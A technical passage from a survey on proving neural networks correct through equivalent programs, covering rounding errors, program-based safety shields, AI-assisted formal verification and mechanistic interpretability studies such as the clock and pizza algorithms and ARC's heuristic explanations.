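Suppose someone has proved that the comparison network and the rule "*a* exceeds *b*" are equivalent on all 1,048,576 inputs. Anything true of the rule's outputs on that domain is then true of the network's outputs too. For example, the outputs should be transitive, meaning that if the output is 1 for (*a*, *b*) and for (*b*, *c*), it is also 1 for (*a*, *c*). Testing this directly on the network means checking about a billion triples. The rule is transitive by a basic fact about numbers, so the equivalent network is transitive on that domain too.

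In general, let $f$ be the network, $P$ the program, $D$ the domain and $\Phi$ a property that relates an input to its output. Then

$$\forall x \in D,\ \Phi(x, P(x)) \quad\text{and}\quad \forall x \in D,\ f(x) = P(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \forall x \in D,\ \Phi(x, f(x))$$

Software engineers already rely on this kind of argument. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, restate its theorem for a new version: if the source program never does anything that C leaves undefined, the compiled code behaves only in ways the source program allows. A programmer can therefore prove a property of the readable source code and rely on it for the machine code.

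The argument applies only to the outputs that the equivalence proof compared. In Somani's quotation proofs, these are the scores of two symbols. Facts about a program's running time or memory use don't carry over to the network.

### When the match is not exact

A program that only approximates the network can still be useful. Suppose the two outputs never differ by more than 0.05, and the network's output must stay below 1.0. If the program's output never exceeds 0.9, the network's never exceeds 0.95, so the network meets the requirement. If the program's output can reach 0.97, the network's might reach 1.02, so this method can't determine whether the network meets the requirement.

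Small differences can add up when outputs affect later inputs. If a controller's output is the number of metres a cart moves at each step, and the network's and program's outputs differ by up to 0.05, their carts could be a metre apart after 20 steps, or further if the difference in position changes later outputs. One remedy is to prove that the program keeps the cart safe even if every output is off by up to 0.05 in either direction. The proof then also covers the network, as long as its outputs stay within 0.05 of the program's in every state the cart can reach.

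High match accuracy is much weaker than a bound on every input. If the network and the rule disagree on 0.03% of inputs, they disagree on about 315, and a single disagreement can break transitivity. If the network wrongly outputs 0 for *a* = 1,000 and *b* = 1 and is right everywhere else, transitivity fails for 998 triples, one for each number from 2 to 999. Proving that the rule has a property on every input therefore doesn't prove that the network has it, because the property may fail on the inputs where the two disagree.

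A bound on the program's failure probability also gives a bound for the network, but a looser one. Suppose a controller runs for 1,000 steps, and at each step the program has a 0.03% chance of being in a state where the network would act differently. The union bound, which adds up these chances, puts the probability of at least one disagreement at no more than 30%. (If the steps were independent, it would be about 26%.) The two runs are identical until the first disagreement, so if the program fails in 1% of runs, the network fails in at most 31%. To keep the added risk in this bound to one percentage point, the disagreement rate would have to be no more than one in 100,000 per step. The rate must also be measured on the states the controller visits, and a test on random inputs may not estimate it well.

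### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Many proofs about neural networks use exact arithmetic, but the software that runs them rounds its results. The usual format, float32, keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent 16,777,216, which is $2^{24}$, but not the next whole number, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 afterwards leaves 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 leaves 1. The answer therefore depends on the order of the operations, and software libraries set that order for speed.

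Rounding can cause errors even in the single neuron that computes *a* − *b*, although a proof in exact arithmetic would certify it as correct on every input. Suppose the hardware stores every running total in bfloat16, which has only 8 significant binary digits. For *a* = 513 and *b* = 512, the neuron adds 512, 1 and −512. In that order, 512 + 1 rounds to 512, so the total is 0 and the output wrongly indicates that *a* doesn't exceed *b*.

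In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) cite 2021 work that fooled verifiers which ignore rounding, and 2025 work that did so through the order of operations. Widening a verifier's ranges to allow for rounding can prevent this, but it loosens the bounds. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prefer to show, where they can, that no rounding happens.

Every weight and input of a unit in the network can be written as a whole number times a power of two. If the absolute values of the terms in the unit's sum add up to at most $2^{24}$, measured in units of the smallest power of two involved, float32 computes every partial sum exactly, in any order. For the neuron that compares *a* and *b*, the total is 1,023 + 1,023 + 1 = 2,047, well below the limit. If every unit meets this condition on every input of a finite domain, and no overflow or extremely small numbers occur, the float32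 network computes the same function as the exact one. Running the real network on every input is then a proof of its behavior on that domain, whatever order the hardware adds the terms in.

Trained weights rarely pass this test because they have long binary expansions. For them, one can bound the rounding error and compare it with the margin. In a single unit with $n$ terms, counting the constant, the error is at most about

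$$n \cdot 2^{-24} \cdot \sum_j |\text{term}_j|$$

If each of the neuron's weights is within 0.02 of its ideal value and the threshold is 0.5, the exact sum always stays at least 0.1 away from the threshold. The sum has 21 terms whose absolute values add up to about 2,047, so rounding changes it by at most 0.0026 and never changes the decision. In a deeper network, each layer also passes on the errors of the layer before, so the bound on the rounding error grows.

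Both arguments assume standard float32 arithmetic or higher precision. They fail for 16-bit formats, for the reduced-precision modes that many graphics processors offer, and for some fast methods of computing convolutions. A certificate must therefore specify the arithmetic as well as the weights.

### Networks written from a specification

Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid extraction by starting from the specification. A language model reads a rule in plain English, such as the checksum for card numbers, and writes a Python program that sets every weight of a small network, so the network needs no training. Since most of the weights are whole numbers or short binary fractions, the networks usually pass the test for exact arithmetic.

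The card-number network has $10^{16}$ possible inputs, far too many to run the network on each one. The certificate instead goes through the digits one position at a time and tracks which combinations of values the hidden units could have reached so far. Only 145 combinations occur, so the check takes about a tenth of a second.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 of 15 networks on every input of a stated domain. One of the 12 needed a repair because the language model had written a constant as 4 instead of 5, which put every date off by a day. The thirteenth network computes income tax and is within $1.90 of the correct amount for every income up to $2 million. The other two do tasks with no exact answer, such as decoding a noisy signal.

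Each certificate comes with an operating range. The shortest-path network stores 4,096 minus the distance to each node and can't store a negative number, so it is right for distances up to 4,096 and returns 4,096 for anything further away. The theorem predicts that the first error on a path whose edges all have length 5 will occur at the 820th step, and it did. The network had passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes, but those tests couldn't reveal the error because no distance in such a graph exceeds 995 when edges have length at most 5. The suggested safeguard is to flag any output of 4,096. Other networks need a check on the input. The calendar network, for example, returns a weekday even for a date that doesn't exist.

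To test whether the approach works beyond the original 15 specifications, Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 30 new ones and gave each to a fresh session of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5. They certified 25 of the 30 first submissions as exact. The other five, all tax schedules, were within 11 cents at every whole dollar when tested in one float32 run, but only one has a proven error bound under a dollar. The new specifications came from four familiar families of task, so the results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

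These certificates are easy to produce because the language model wrote weights with a simple structure. Trained networks would be much harder to certify, and none of the certificates covers a transformer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also acknowledge that a program is simpler than a network for a stand-alone rule. They see a use for written networks where the hardware only runs networks, or where one model has to combine exact and learned parts.

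### Running the program instead

If a verified program performs the task well enough, one can deploy it instead of the network. The proof then applies to the software that runs, so one doesn't need to prove that the program is equivalent to the network, and the network's rounding doesn't matter. A program that matches the network poorly may perform worse, but the proof still holds.

The best-known early example is VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018. It turns a network trained to control something into a decision tree, a program made of nested if-then questions. Simply copying the network's actions works badly, because a slightly wrong tree soon reaches states the network never visited. VIPER therefore runs the tree, records the states it reaches, looks up what the network would do there, and trains a new tree on all the data so far. It also gives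 more weight to states where a mistake could do more harm. For example, if the best action in a state has an estimated value of 10, the state gets a weight of 0.1 when the worst action's value is 9.9 and a weight of 10 when it is 0.

Bastani and colleagues proved that one such tree never loses a toy version of the video game Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a cart. Both trees performed as well as the original networks. Both problems are small, with states that consist of a few numbers, such as the position of a ball. In 2022, MAVIPER extended the method to several interacting agents.

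A trained network can also supply hints for a program that someone verifies separately. Kobayashi, Sekiyama and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Neural-Network-Guided Program Synthesis and Verification*, trained a network with eight hidden units to recognize pairs of whole numbers that satisfy two inequalities. In four of the units, the two weights and the constant were roughly in the ratio 2 : 3 : 9, and in the other four roughly 4 : 1 : 0. This suggests the expressions $2x_1 + 3x_2 + 9$ and $4x_1 + x_2$, and a standard search then finds the right combination:

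$$4x_1 + x_2 > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 2x_1 + 3x_2 + 9 < 0$$

Formal verification uses such formulas mainly as candidate invariants. An invariant is a fact that stays true throughout a program's run, and a verifier needs invariants to prove the program correct. If a candidate is wrong, the proof fails and the verifier tries another, so it doesn't matter whether the formula matches the network.

### Guarding the network with a program

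Often the program is safe but performs worse than the network. In that case, the network can still select the actions, while a program overrides any that are dangerous.

For example, suppose a network sets how much water to pour into a tank that holds 100 litres and drains 4 litres per step. The backup program always pours 4 litres, which keeps the level constant. The guard computes what the level would be after pouring the network's amount. If the level would be between 0 and 100 litres, the guard uses that amount, and otherwise it pours 4 litres. A tank that starts within the limits therefore stays within them, whatever the network outputs. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it holds for a network of any size.

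He Zhu and colleagues built guards of this kind in 2019 and called them shields. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, they first trained a network as the controller, then found an ordinary program that imitates it, and verified the program instead of the network. The verification produces a set of states that the system never leaves under the program's control, and the network may act only if its action keeps the system inside that set. In 2020, Greg Anderson and colleagues kept updating the shield while the network was learning, so that training was safe too. A 2023 follow-up handled environments whose behaviour must be learned.

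The guarantee depends on the model of the environment. If the drain lets out only 3 litres while the tank is full, the backup program itself makes it overflow. A guard can also be too restrictive. If the set of safe states is small, the program takes over most of the time and the network's skill goes mostly unused.

### The proposal to turn networks into verifiable code

Tegmark and Omohundro want programs to replace neural networks in powerful AI systems that people deploy. Networks would still do the learning, but the deployed systems would consist of proof-carrying code, which is software that can produce a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Hardware would run only such code. They concede that leaving out neural networks is controversial, but they consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify.

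Tegmark and Omohundro base their case on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. One existing checker, which can handle proofs in most of mathematics, is 300 lines of Python. People who trust the checker can therefore let an AI system they don't trust write both the code and the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways of getting the code. A language model could write down what it has learned, as a physicist writes down the laws of motion, but they worry that doing this fully may require human-level general intelligence, by which time it might be too late. Or another AI system could extract the algorithm from the network's weights.

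They also argue that only proof is enough. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find out how. This is right in principle, because checking every state would prove any true property of such a machine. But the proof might be far too long to write down, as with the check of all ten-token sequences, so failing to find one doesn't show that a violation exists.

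A more basic objection is that a broadly competent model may have no compact equivalent program. Code containing everything a language model has stored could be as hard to check as the weights. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that many people consider formal verification unattainable for powerful systems. They present their results on small tasks only as evidence that automatically converting networks into code is "not entirely impossible".

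Tegmark and Omohundro have a partial reply, which is that a program can be long if it divides into parts that one can verify separately. If finding a proof of length *n* means searching $2^n$ possibilities, finding two proofs of length 30 takes about two billion steps, while finding a single proof of length 60 takes about $10^{18}$. Large software projects are feasible for this reason. But nobody designs a trained network in parts, as people do with software, and nobody has yet shown by extracting programs that large networks divide so neatly.

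They also suggest starting with goals that are easier to specify, such as making it impossible to log in to a computer without valid credentials. Proving this about a login system would be much easier than converting a language model into code, and it would still protect the computer from the model. This seems the most convincing version of the proposal, but it guards against the network without converting it, so it doesn't show that conversion is possible.

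### Cheaper proofs

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two really hard steps were writing the code and proving it correct. AI systems have since made the proofs much easier to produce.

In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verify code in Microsoft's cryptographic library. Early in the project, they took about six months to verify one layer of one encryption algorithm. By September 2026, an AI agent could formalize, implement and verify an additional algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. They decline to give a productivity figure because their other tools improved at the same time.

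Wang and colleagues ported CompCert's verified core from the proof language Rocq to another, Lean. The first version of CompCert took about three person-years. The port covered modules with 149,038 lines of Rocq and took one expert, directing many AI agents, about six weeks. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interventions gave technical direction. A port is easier than a new proof, because the agents could follow the old definitions and proofs. Lean (2026), the project behind the language, reports that a researcher working with Claude verified a safety checker for a smart-contract language in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

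In another example, Anthropic reports that its agents wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, and writing it took about six billion output tokens. The company is describing its own product, but Lean checked the proof, and a separate tool confirmed that the theorem's statement matches the one in Lean's standard mathematical library.

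None of these projects started from a trained network. Proving something about a network through a program also requires extracting the program, showing that it matches the network, and writing a specification. If those jobs take 12 weeks and the proof about the program takes 20, doing the proof in a tenth of the time cuts the total from 32 weeks to 14, of which the other jobs take 12.

AI agents are good at proofs partly because a checker rejects every mistake, so they can keep trying. Extraction has a similar checker when the domain is small enough to prove equivalence, so agents could keep proposing programs for the comparison network until one passed. No such check exists for a large network on an open-ended domain, so proposing programs faster doesn't help as much.

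### Getting the specification right

A computer can't check whether a formal specification captures what people want. When the agents of Wang and colleagues first translated CompCert's theorems into Lean, 1,091 of the statements came out as simply "True". The files compiled without errors, and "True" is trivial to prove. Wang and colleagues caught the problem because they had other agents compare every statement with the original before the main work on proofs began, a check that is possible only when a correct original exists.

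*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) makes this objection in general terms. People don't need to review a machine-checked proof, but they do need to review the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker, since a mistake in any of them can undermine the result. When proofs were rare and laborious, readers could assume that experts had chosen the statements with care. Now that AI produces proofs in bulk, Keles thinks people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the proven properties and the assumptions behind them. He also doubts that user-facing software, such as an interface, has a single notion of correctness to verify.

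Ho and colleagues copy each cryptographic standard into Lean almost line by line, so that a reviewer can compare the two. They run the Lean version on official test cases and prove properties it should have, such as that decryption reverses encryption. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify code behind the messaging app Signal in four weeks, and human experts reviewed every specification. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, warned against letting AI write both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to letting candidates set their own exam.

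Cryptography is a favourable case for formal verification because it has detailed written standards. People most need neural networks for tasks that have no such standards, such as recognising pedestrians in photographs or giving helpful answers. For these tasks, one can still specify narrower properties, such as a limit on a car's speed near anything that might be a pedestrian.

An extracted program can also help people write the specification. Someone who asks for a network that compares two numbers may not have thought about ties. If extraction returns "*a* is at least *b*", a person can see that the program returns true for ties and decide whether it should before attempting a proof.

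## Judging whether the program describes the network's internal mechanism

Proving that a network and a program are equivalent doesn't show that they work the same way, because different algorithms can compute the same function. Scanning and subtracting, for example, are two ways to compare *a* and *b*.

Trained networks can differ in this way too. The best-studied case is modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping round at 59, a task with only 3,481 possible input pairs. They argue that networks that got every sum right had learned different algorithms, which they call the clock and the pizza.

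### Clocks and pizzas

Both algorithms start by placing the numbers evenly around a circle. In the clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found in similar networks, the network adds the two angles. It stores each position as a pair of coordinates, so it adds angles by multiplying coordinates, which attention can do.

In the pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint of the two positions instead. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9. Both pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and every pair that does has its midpoint on the line through 3 and 9, so the line gives the answer. The network has to treat opposite directions as the same, which requires an absolute value rather than a multiplication, and ReLU units compute absolute values easily.

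The network gives every possible answer $c$ a score and picks the highest. If $w$ is the angle between the positions of 0 and 1, the scores are

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the pizza score is the same for every $c$, so it doesn't change which answer scores highest. But it shrinks as *a* and *b* move towards opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but the factor falls to about 0.03 for the pairs closest to opposite, so a small error can change the answer. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair on opposite sides of one circle is closer together on another.

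Zhong and colleagues defined metrics for these differences and applied the metrics to a standard transformer and to one whose attention they had fixed at a constant.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to a small change in the position of *a* and to the same change in the position of *b*. In the pizza algorithm, only the midpoint matters, so the responses are equal. In the clock algorithm, the network multiplies the coordinates, so the effect of moving *a* depends on where *b* is. Distance irrelevance is the spread of the correct answer's score among inputs with the same difference *a* − *b*, divided by the spread among all inputs. It is low for the pizza algorithm, whose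 score depends on that difference. By both measures, the network with constant attention uses the pizza algorithm and the standard one uses the clock algorithm.

Distance irrelevance is calculated only from output scores. These two networks give the same answers with different patterns of scores, so whether they compute the same function depends on whether we count the answers or the scores as the output.

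Zhong and colleagues also deleted all but one circle from each network. A network that uses the pizza formula should then fail at particular differences between *a* and *b*. The constant-attention network's accuracy did fall to zero at some differences, and to 32.8% overall, while the standard network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. However, the clock formula doesn't explain why the standard network's scores varied with the sum *a* + *b*. Zhong and colleagues attribute this variation to an imperfect final step.

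Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

The original account of the pizza algorithm didn't explain how the network's MLP computes its output. It established only what the output is, by running the MLP on every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the computation as numerical integration. Each neuron uses the two positions rotated by its own angle, and the sum over many neurons approximates an integral whose value is proportional to the pizza formula.

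### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks, pizzas and plain feed-forward networks all follow the same, more abstract algorithm. They base it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Exact remainders of this kind don't help here because the modulus, 59, is prime. Instead, each circle narrows the sum down to a group of neighbouring candidates, and a handful of circles together leave one. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In this view, clock and pizza are different implementations of the same algorithm, like two versions of a search program, one using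 a queue and the other a linked list.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the networks also match in their internal geometry. They downloaded an original clock network and an original pizza network and examined one circle's neurons in each. In both, two numbers per input captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the disc of midpoints expected from the pizza algorithm. They then trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the two kinds of transformer were about 0.02 to 0.03 apart, and both were about 0.17 to 0.21 from a feed-forward network that receives the two positions side by side.

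Their other results fit the claim less well. The two kinds of transformer differed by 0.78 in gradient symmetricity, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves call a very strong difference, although some individual networks overlap. They also found that a few neurons in the standard transformers respond directly to *a* + *b*, as expected if attention does some multiplying. The original clock is probably less pure than Zhong and colleagues thought, but the two designs don't work identically.

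Part of the disagreement is about the level of description. "Each circle narrows down the sum" is true of both kinds of network, while "the network multiplies coordinates" is true of one at best.

### Intervening on the comparison network

An intervention can test a more specific claim, such as one about where the recurrent version of the comparison network stores the program's single bit, *s*. The network reads the columns from last to first, so after five columns, *s* is 1 exactly when the last five bits of *a* form a larger number than the last five bits of *b*.

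Suppose the network has eight hidden units, and someone claims that unit 3 holds *s*. To test this, an experimenter stops the network after five columns, replaces unit 3's value with the one it has at the same point for another input, and lets the network finish. The experimenter uses the program to predict each result in advance.

| Original input | *s* after five columns | Value of unit 3 taken from | *s* there | Predicted output |
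|---|---|---|---|---|
| 613, 610 | 1 | 2, 5 | 0 | changes from 1 to 0 |
| 613, 610 | 1 | 30, 1 | 1 | stays at 1 |
| 613, 500 | 0 | 5, 2 | 1 | stays at 1 |

In the first row, the leading five bits of 613 and 610 are the same, so the rest of the calculation doesn't change *s*, and the network should wrongly output that 613 doesn't exceed 610. In the last row, the leading bits differ, so they should override whatever value the experimenter inserted.

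Overwriting all eight units would reveal nothing about the mechanism. The full state depends only on the columns read so far, so replacing it is the same as running the network on an ordinary input that combines the last five bits of one pair with the leading bits of another. The test provides evidence about the mechanism only because it changes one part of the state and leaves the rest unchanged.

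If the output in the first row stays at 1, unit 3 may have nothing to do with *s*, or the network may keep a second copy elsewhere. Replacing a component with program code has a similar weakness. An unchanged output is weak evidence that the code does the component's job if deleting the component would also have left the output unchanged, as with many of the attention heads that Hayes and colleagues replaced, or if the network learned to bypass the code during retraining, as in Somani's model. A replacement test should therefore be paired with a deletion test.

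More than one program can pass every row. For example, another program keeps a number *d* instead of the bit *s*. At each column it halves *d*, adds *a*'s bit and subtracts *b*'s bit, and after the last column it returns 1 if *d* is positive. After five columns of 613 and 610, *d* is 3/16. Because *d* always stays between −2 and 2, its halved value can never outweigh a column in which the bits differ. Swapping values of *d* between inputs therefore has the same effect on the output as swapping values of *s*, so both programs predict the whole table. Looking at unit 3 directly would distinguish them, because after five columns *s* can take only two values and *d* can take 63.

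### Three explanations of networks that combine permutations

A dispute over another small task shows how hard it is to choose between explanations. A permutation is a way of rearranging a fixed number of objects, and carrying out two in a row gives another permutation. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called $S_5$. A network with one hidden layer can learn to compute the result for all 14,400 ordered pairs.

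In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda used matrices to explain such networks. Each permutation can be assigned a matrix so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations. In their account, the network converts the two inputs to matrices, multiplies them, and outputs the permutation whose matrix best fits the product. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same task and proposed a process of elimination. A neuron doesn't activate if the combined permutation sends, for example, the second object to the fourth place. Otherwise it raises the scores of the permutations that don't do this, and the combined effect of enough such neurons leaves one candidate.

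*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* reports structure missing from both earlier accounts. In the typical case for $S_5$, the weights contain five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each permutation's matrix only rearranges these vectors. For $S_4$, the permutations of four objects, the vectors can form the corners of a tetrahedron. For $A_5$, which contains half the permutations in $S_5$, they can form the corners of an icosahedron. The network has at least one neuron for each pair of vectors. A neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they fit both the matrix account and the elimination account, so each account describes part of the pattern.

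The new account also explains why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix for $S_5$ much more often than another kind that would also work. The common kind needs at least five vectors, and so 25 pairs, while the rare kind needs at least ten vectors, and so 100 pairs.

To compare the explanations, the researchers turned them into proofs of accuracy, as Gross and colleagues had done for finding the largest number. If a network follows the new account exactly, it treats all 14,400 inputs alike, and running one of them is enough. A real network follows it only roughly. The proof therefore constructs an ideal network from the explanation, finds the margin by which the right answer wins there, and bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones. An input counts as proven if the margin is larger than that distance. For 100 networks trained on $S_5$, the averages were:

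| Basis of the proof | Proven accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Elimination | 0% | not reported |
| Unified explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The matrix account doesn't say how the ReLU units carry out the multiplication, and the researchers couldn't get a useful bound from it either.

The average bound was 50.4%, but few networks were near it. About half had a bound close to 100%, and most of the others had a bound of zero. The researchers found that 45 of the 100 networks departed from the explanation, for example because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7%. That average probably makes the explanation look better than it is, since the researchers looked for departures among the networks where the proof had failed. Even so, the failed proofs were useful because they led the researchers to networks they didn't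 understand.

A bound of zero doesn't refute the elimination account, because an informal explanation can be turned into a proof in different ways, and a less pessimistic proof might have given a better bound. Stander and colleagues had supported their account with interventions. When the later researchers repeated these on a network that the elimination account can't describe, the results pointed in the same direction. Passing the intervention tests was therefore weak evidence for the account, although failing one would have counted strongly against it.

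### When several explanations pass

Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that many circuits and two different algorithms passed the same tests on XOR, which suggests that the problem is general. Researchers usually either find a circuit and then interpret it, or start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network. According to Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, the XOR result means that neither approach leads to a unique explanation.

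Sun and Toneva ask the narrower question of whether two networks share an explanation, which may be answerable without knowing what the explanation is. They call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, the programs that store *s* and *d* are not equivalent. A network that stores *d* also stores *s*, because *s* is 1 exactly when *d* is positive, but a network that stores only *s* does not store the size of the difference.

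Nobody can list every network that implements an explanation, so Sun and Toneva approximate the full set by making variants of each network, altering components that don't affect the task. They check whether a network's internal vectors are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. The score is 0 if its own variant is always closer, and 1 if each is closer half the time, which means the comparison doesn't distinguish the two networks.

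The first test used transformers written by hand to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the programs sort the numbers and two count them, and each had 100 variants. The score averaged 0.43 for pairs within the sorting group and 0.01 for pairs of one sorting and one counting program.

They then tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this in GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia family. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but the high scores within each family may partly reflect other things the models share, including much of their design. The method also requires someone to work out first which components matter.

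For verification, which is Tegmark and Omohundro's aim, an account doesn't need to be unique, because any faithful one will do. McCracken and colleagues instead suggest that rival accounts may turn out to be versions of one abstract algorithm.

Both replies fail once someone asks a question on which the accounts differ. Suppose an engineer wants to run the comparison network on hardware that adds errors of up to 0.1 to each hidden unit. If unit 3 holds *s* as two well-separated values, such errors should do no harm. If it holds *d*, then after five columns of 609 and 608 its value is only 1/16, and an error of −0.1 makes it negative and the final answer wrong. The two accounts therefore imply opposite conclusions about whether the hardware is suitable, even though both were faithful under every swap in the table.

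### Explanations that nobody can read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, drops the requirement that people understand the explanation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes explanations written in a formal language. These explanations may be as long as the network's weights and just as unreadable, so they needn't be compact programs. An algorithm would use such an explanation to estimate something about the network, such as how often it gives a harmful output.

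ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than its weights, that lets an algorithm make such estimates at least as accurately on average as running random inputs for the same computing time would. The algorithm must derive its estimates from the network's structure, so if it runs 100 inputs and gets the output 1 each time, it may not extrapolate to other inputs. ARC requires good estimates for a range of randomly chosen questions about the network, too many for a short explanation to list the answers, because an explanation for a single question could simply contain the right number.

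These estimates are not proofs. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks, because a proof must allow for every accidental interaction between their parts. ARC instead assumes that there is no interaction until someone points one out. Mathematicians reason like this about π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of its digits are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate. For the transformers that find the largest number, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. However, such an estimate can be wrong if the network has structure that nobody has noticed.

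ARC scores an explanation by how surprising the network's behaviour remains once one has it:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The total is measured in bits, and lower is better. ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each output is like a coin flip, so the total is 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR takes one bit. Since an OR gate gives TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, each output then needs about 0.415 bits, and the total falls to about 107. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half. Checking this gate by gate takes 23 bits, but the outputs then need no further bits, because a statement or its negation is always true.

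The score can also be used to judge lookup tables. If a network has memorized 1,000 random labels, no explanation scores better than the table, so ARC would accept the table. If the labels follow the comparison rule, an explanation that uses the rule can have a much lower total than the table. ARC suggests comparing an explanation's total with the bits of optimization used to select the network. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

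### A ten-parameter network that almost follows the rule

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. In the task ARC has studied most, a recurrent network reads a list of real numbers and has to give the position of the second-largest.

The smallest network for this task has ten parameters and takes two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so this is the comparison task again, with real numbers in place of bits. The rule fits on one line, but the network's output doesn't match it on about one random input in 13,000.

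ARC can explain the errors exactly. The network's choice depends on the sign of

$$a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. In four of the regions, knowing which of them is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. The other two regions contain the line $x_0 = x_1$, where the correct answer changes, and there the rule requires $a_0$ and $a_1$ to be equal. Training made them equal only to about one part in 2,048. The network therefore changes its answer along a slightly tilted line, and it is wrong in the thin wedge between the two lines. The wedge takes up about $1/(2\pi \times 2^{11})$ of the plane, or one part in 13,000.

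A program equivalent to this network must include those slightly unequal coefficients, but "give the position of the smaller number" leaves them out. The network's architecture doesn't require unequal coefficients. With weights that ARC chose by hand, all 1 or −1, the same network computes $x_1 - x_0$ in one hidden unit and $x_0 - x_1$ in the other, keeps whichever is positive, and is always right.

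The explanation of the trained network has a total surprise of about 40 bits. The signs and sizes of the weights account for 14, the four easy regions for 4, and the two near-equalities for 22. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the optimization that went into training, so it counts the network as fully understood.

ARC believes that it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, which takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC has worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden units do. Some track the largest number so far, and others the largest number with one position left out. Using the same idea, ARC designed a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but this network has 22 hidden units, and most of the trained network's units have no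 counterpart among them. ARC would regard it as a major breakthrough if someone could estimate the trained network's accuracy from its structure as well as random sampling does.

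## Estimating behaviour on new, rare and shifted inputs

ARC compares its explanations with random sampling because sampling works on any network, even one nobody understands. Even if nobody can prove that a program is equivalent to a network, a sample can show roughly how often the program gets the task wrong and how often its output differs from the network's. These two error rates need different tests, since one can be low while the other is high.

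### Why a short program that fits is probably almost right

Suppose someone who has only the 1,000 labelled examples finds a 60-bit rule that fits them all. Any one program that is wrong on 10% of inputs would fit 1,000 independent examples with a probability of about $10^{-46}$. But there are many programs, and if enough of them are wrong, some will fit by chance. The Occam bound accounts for both the probability that a wrong program fits and the number of programs.

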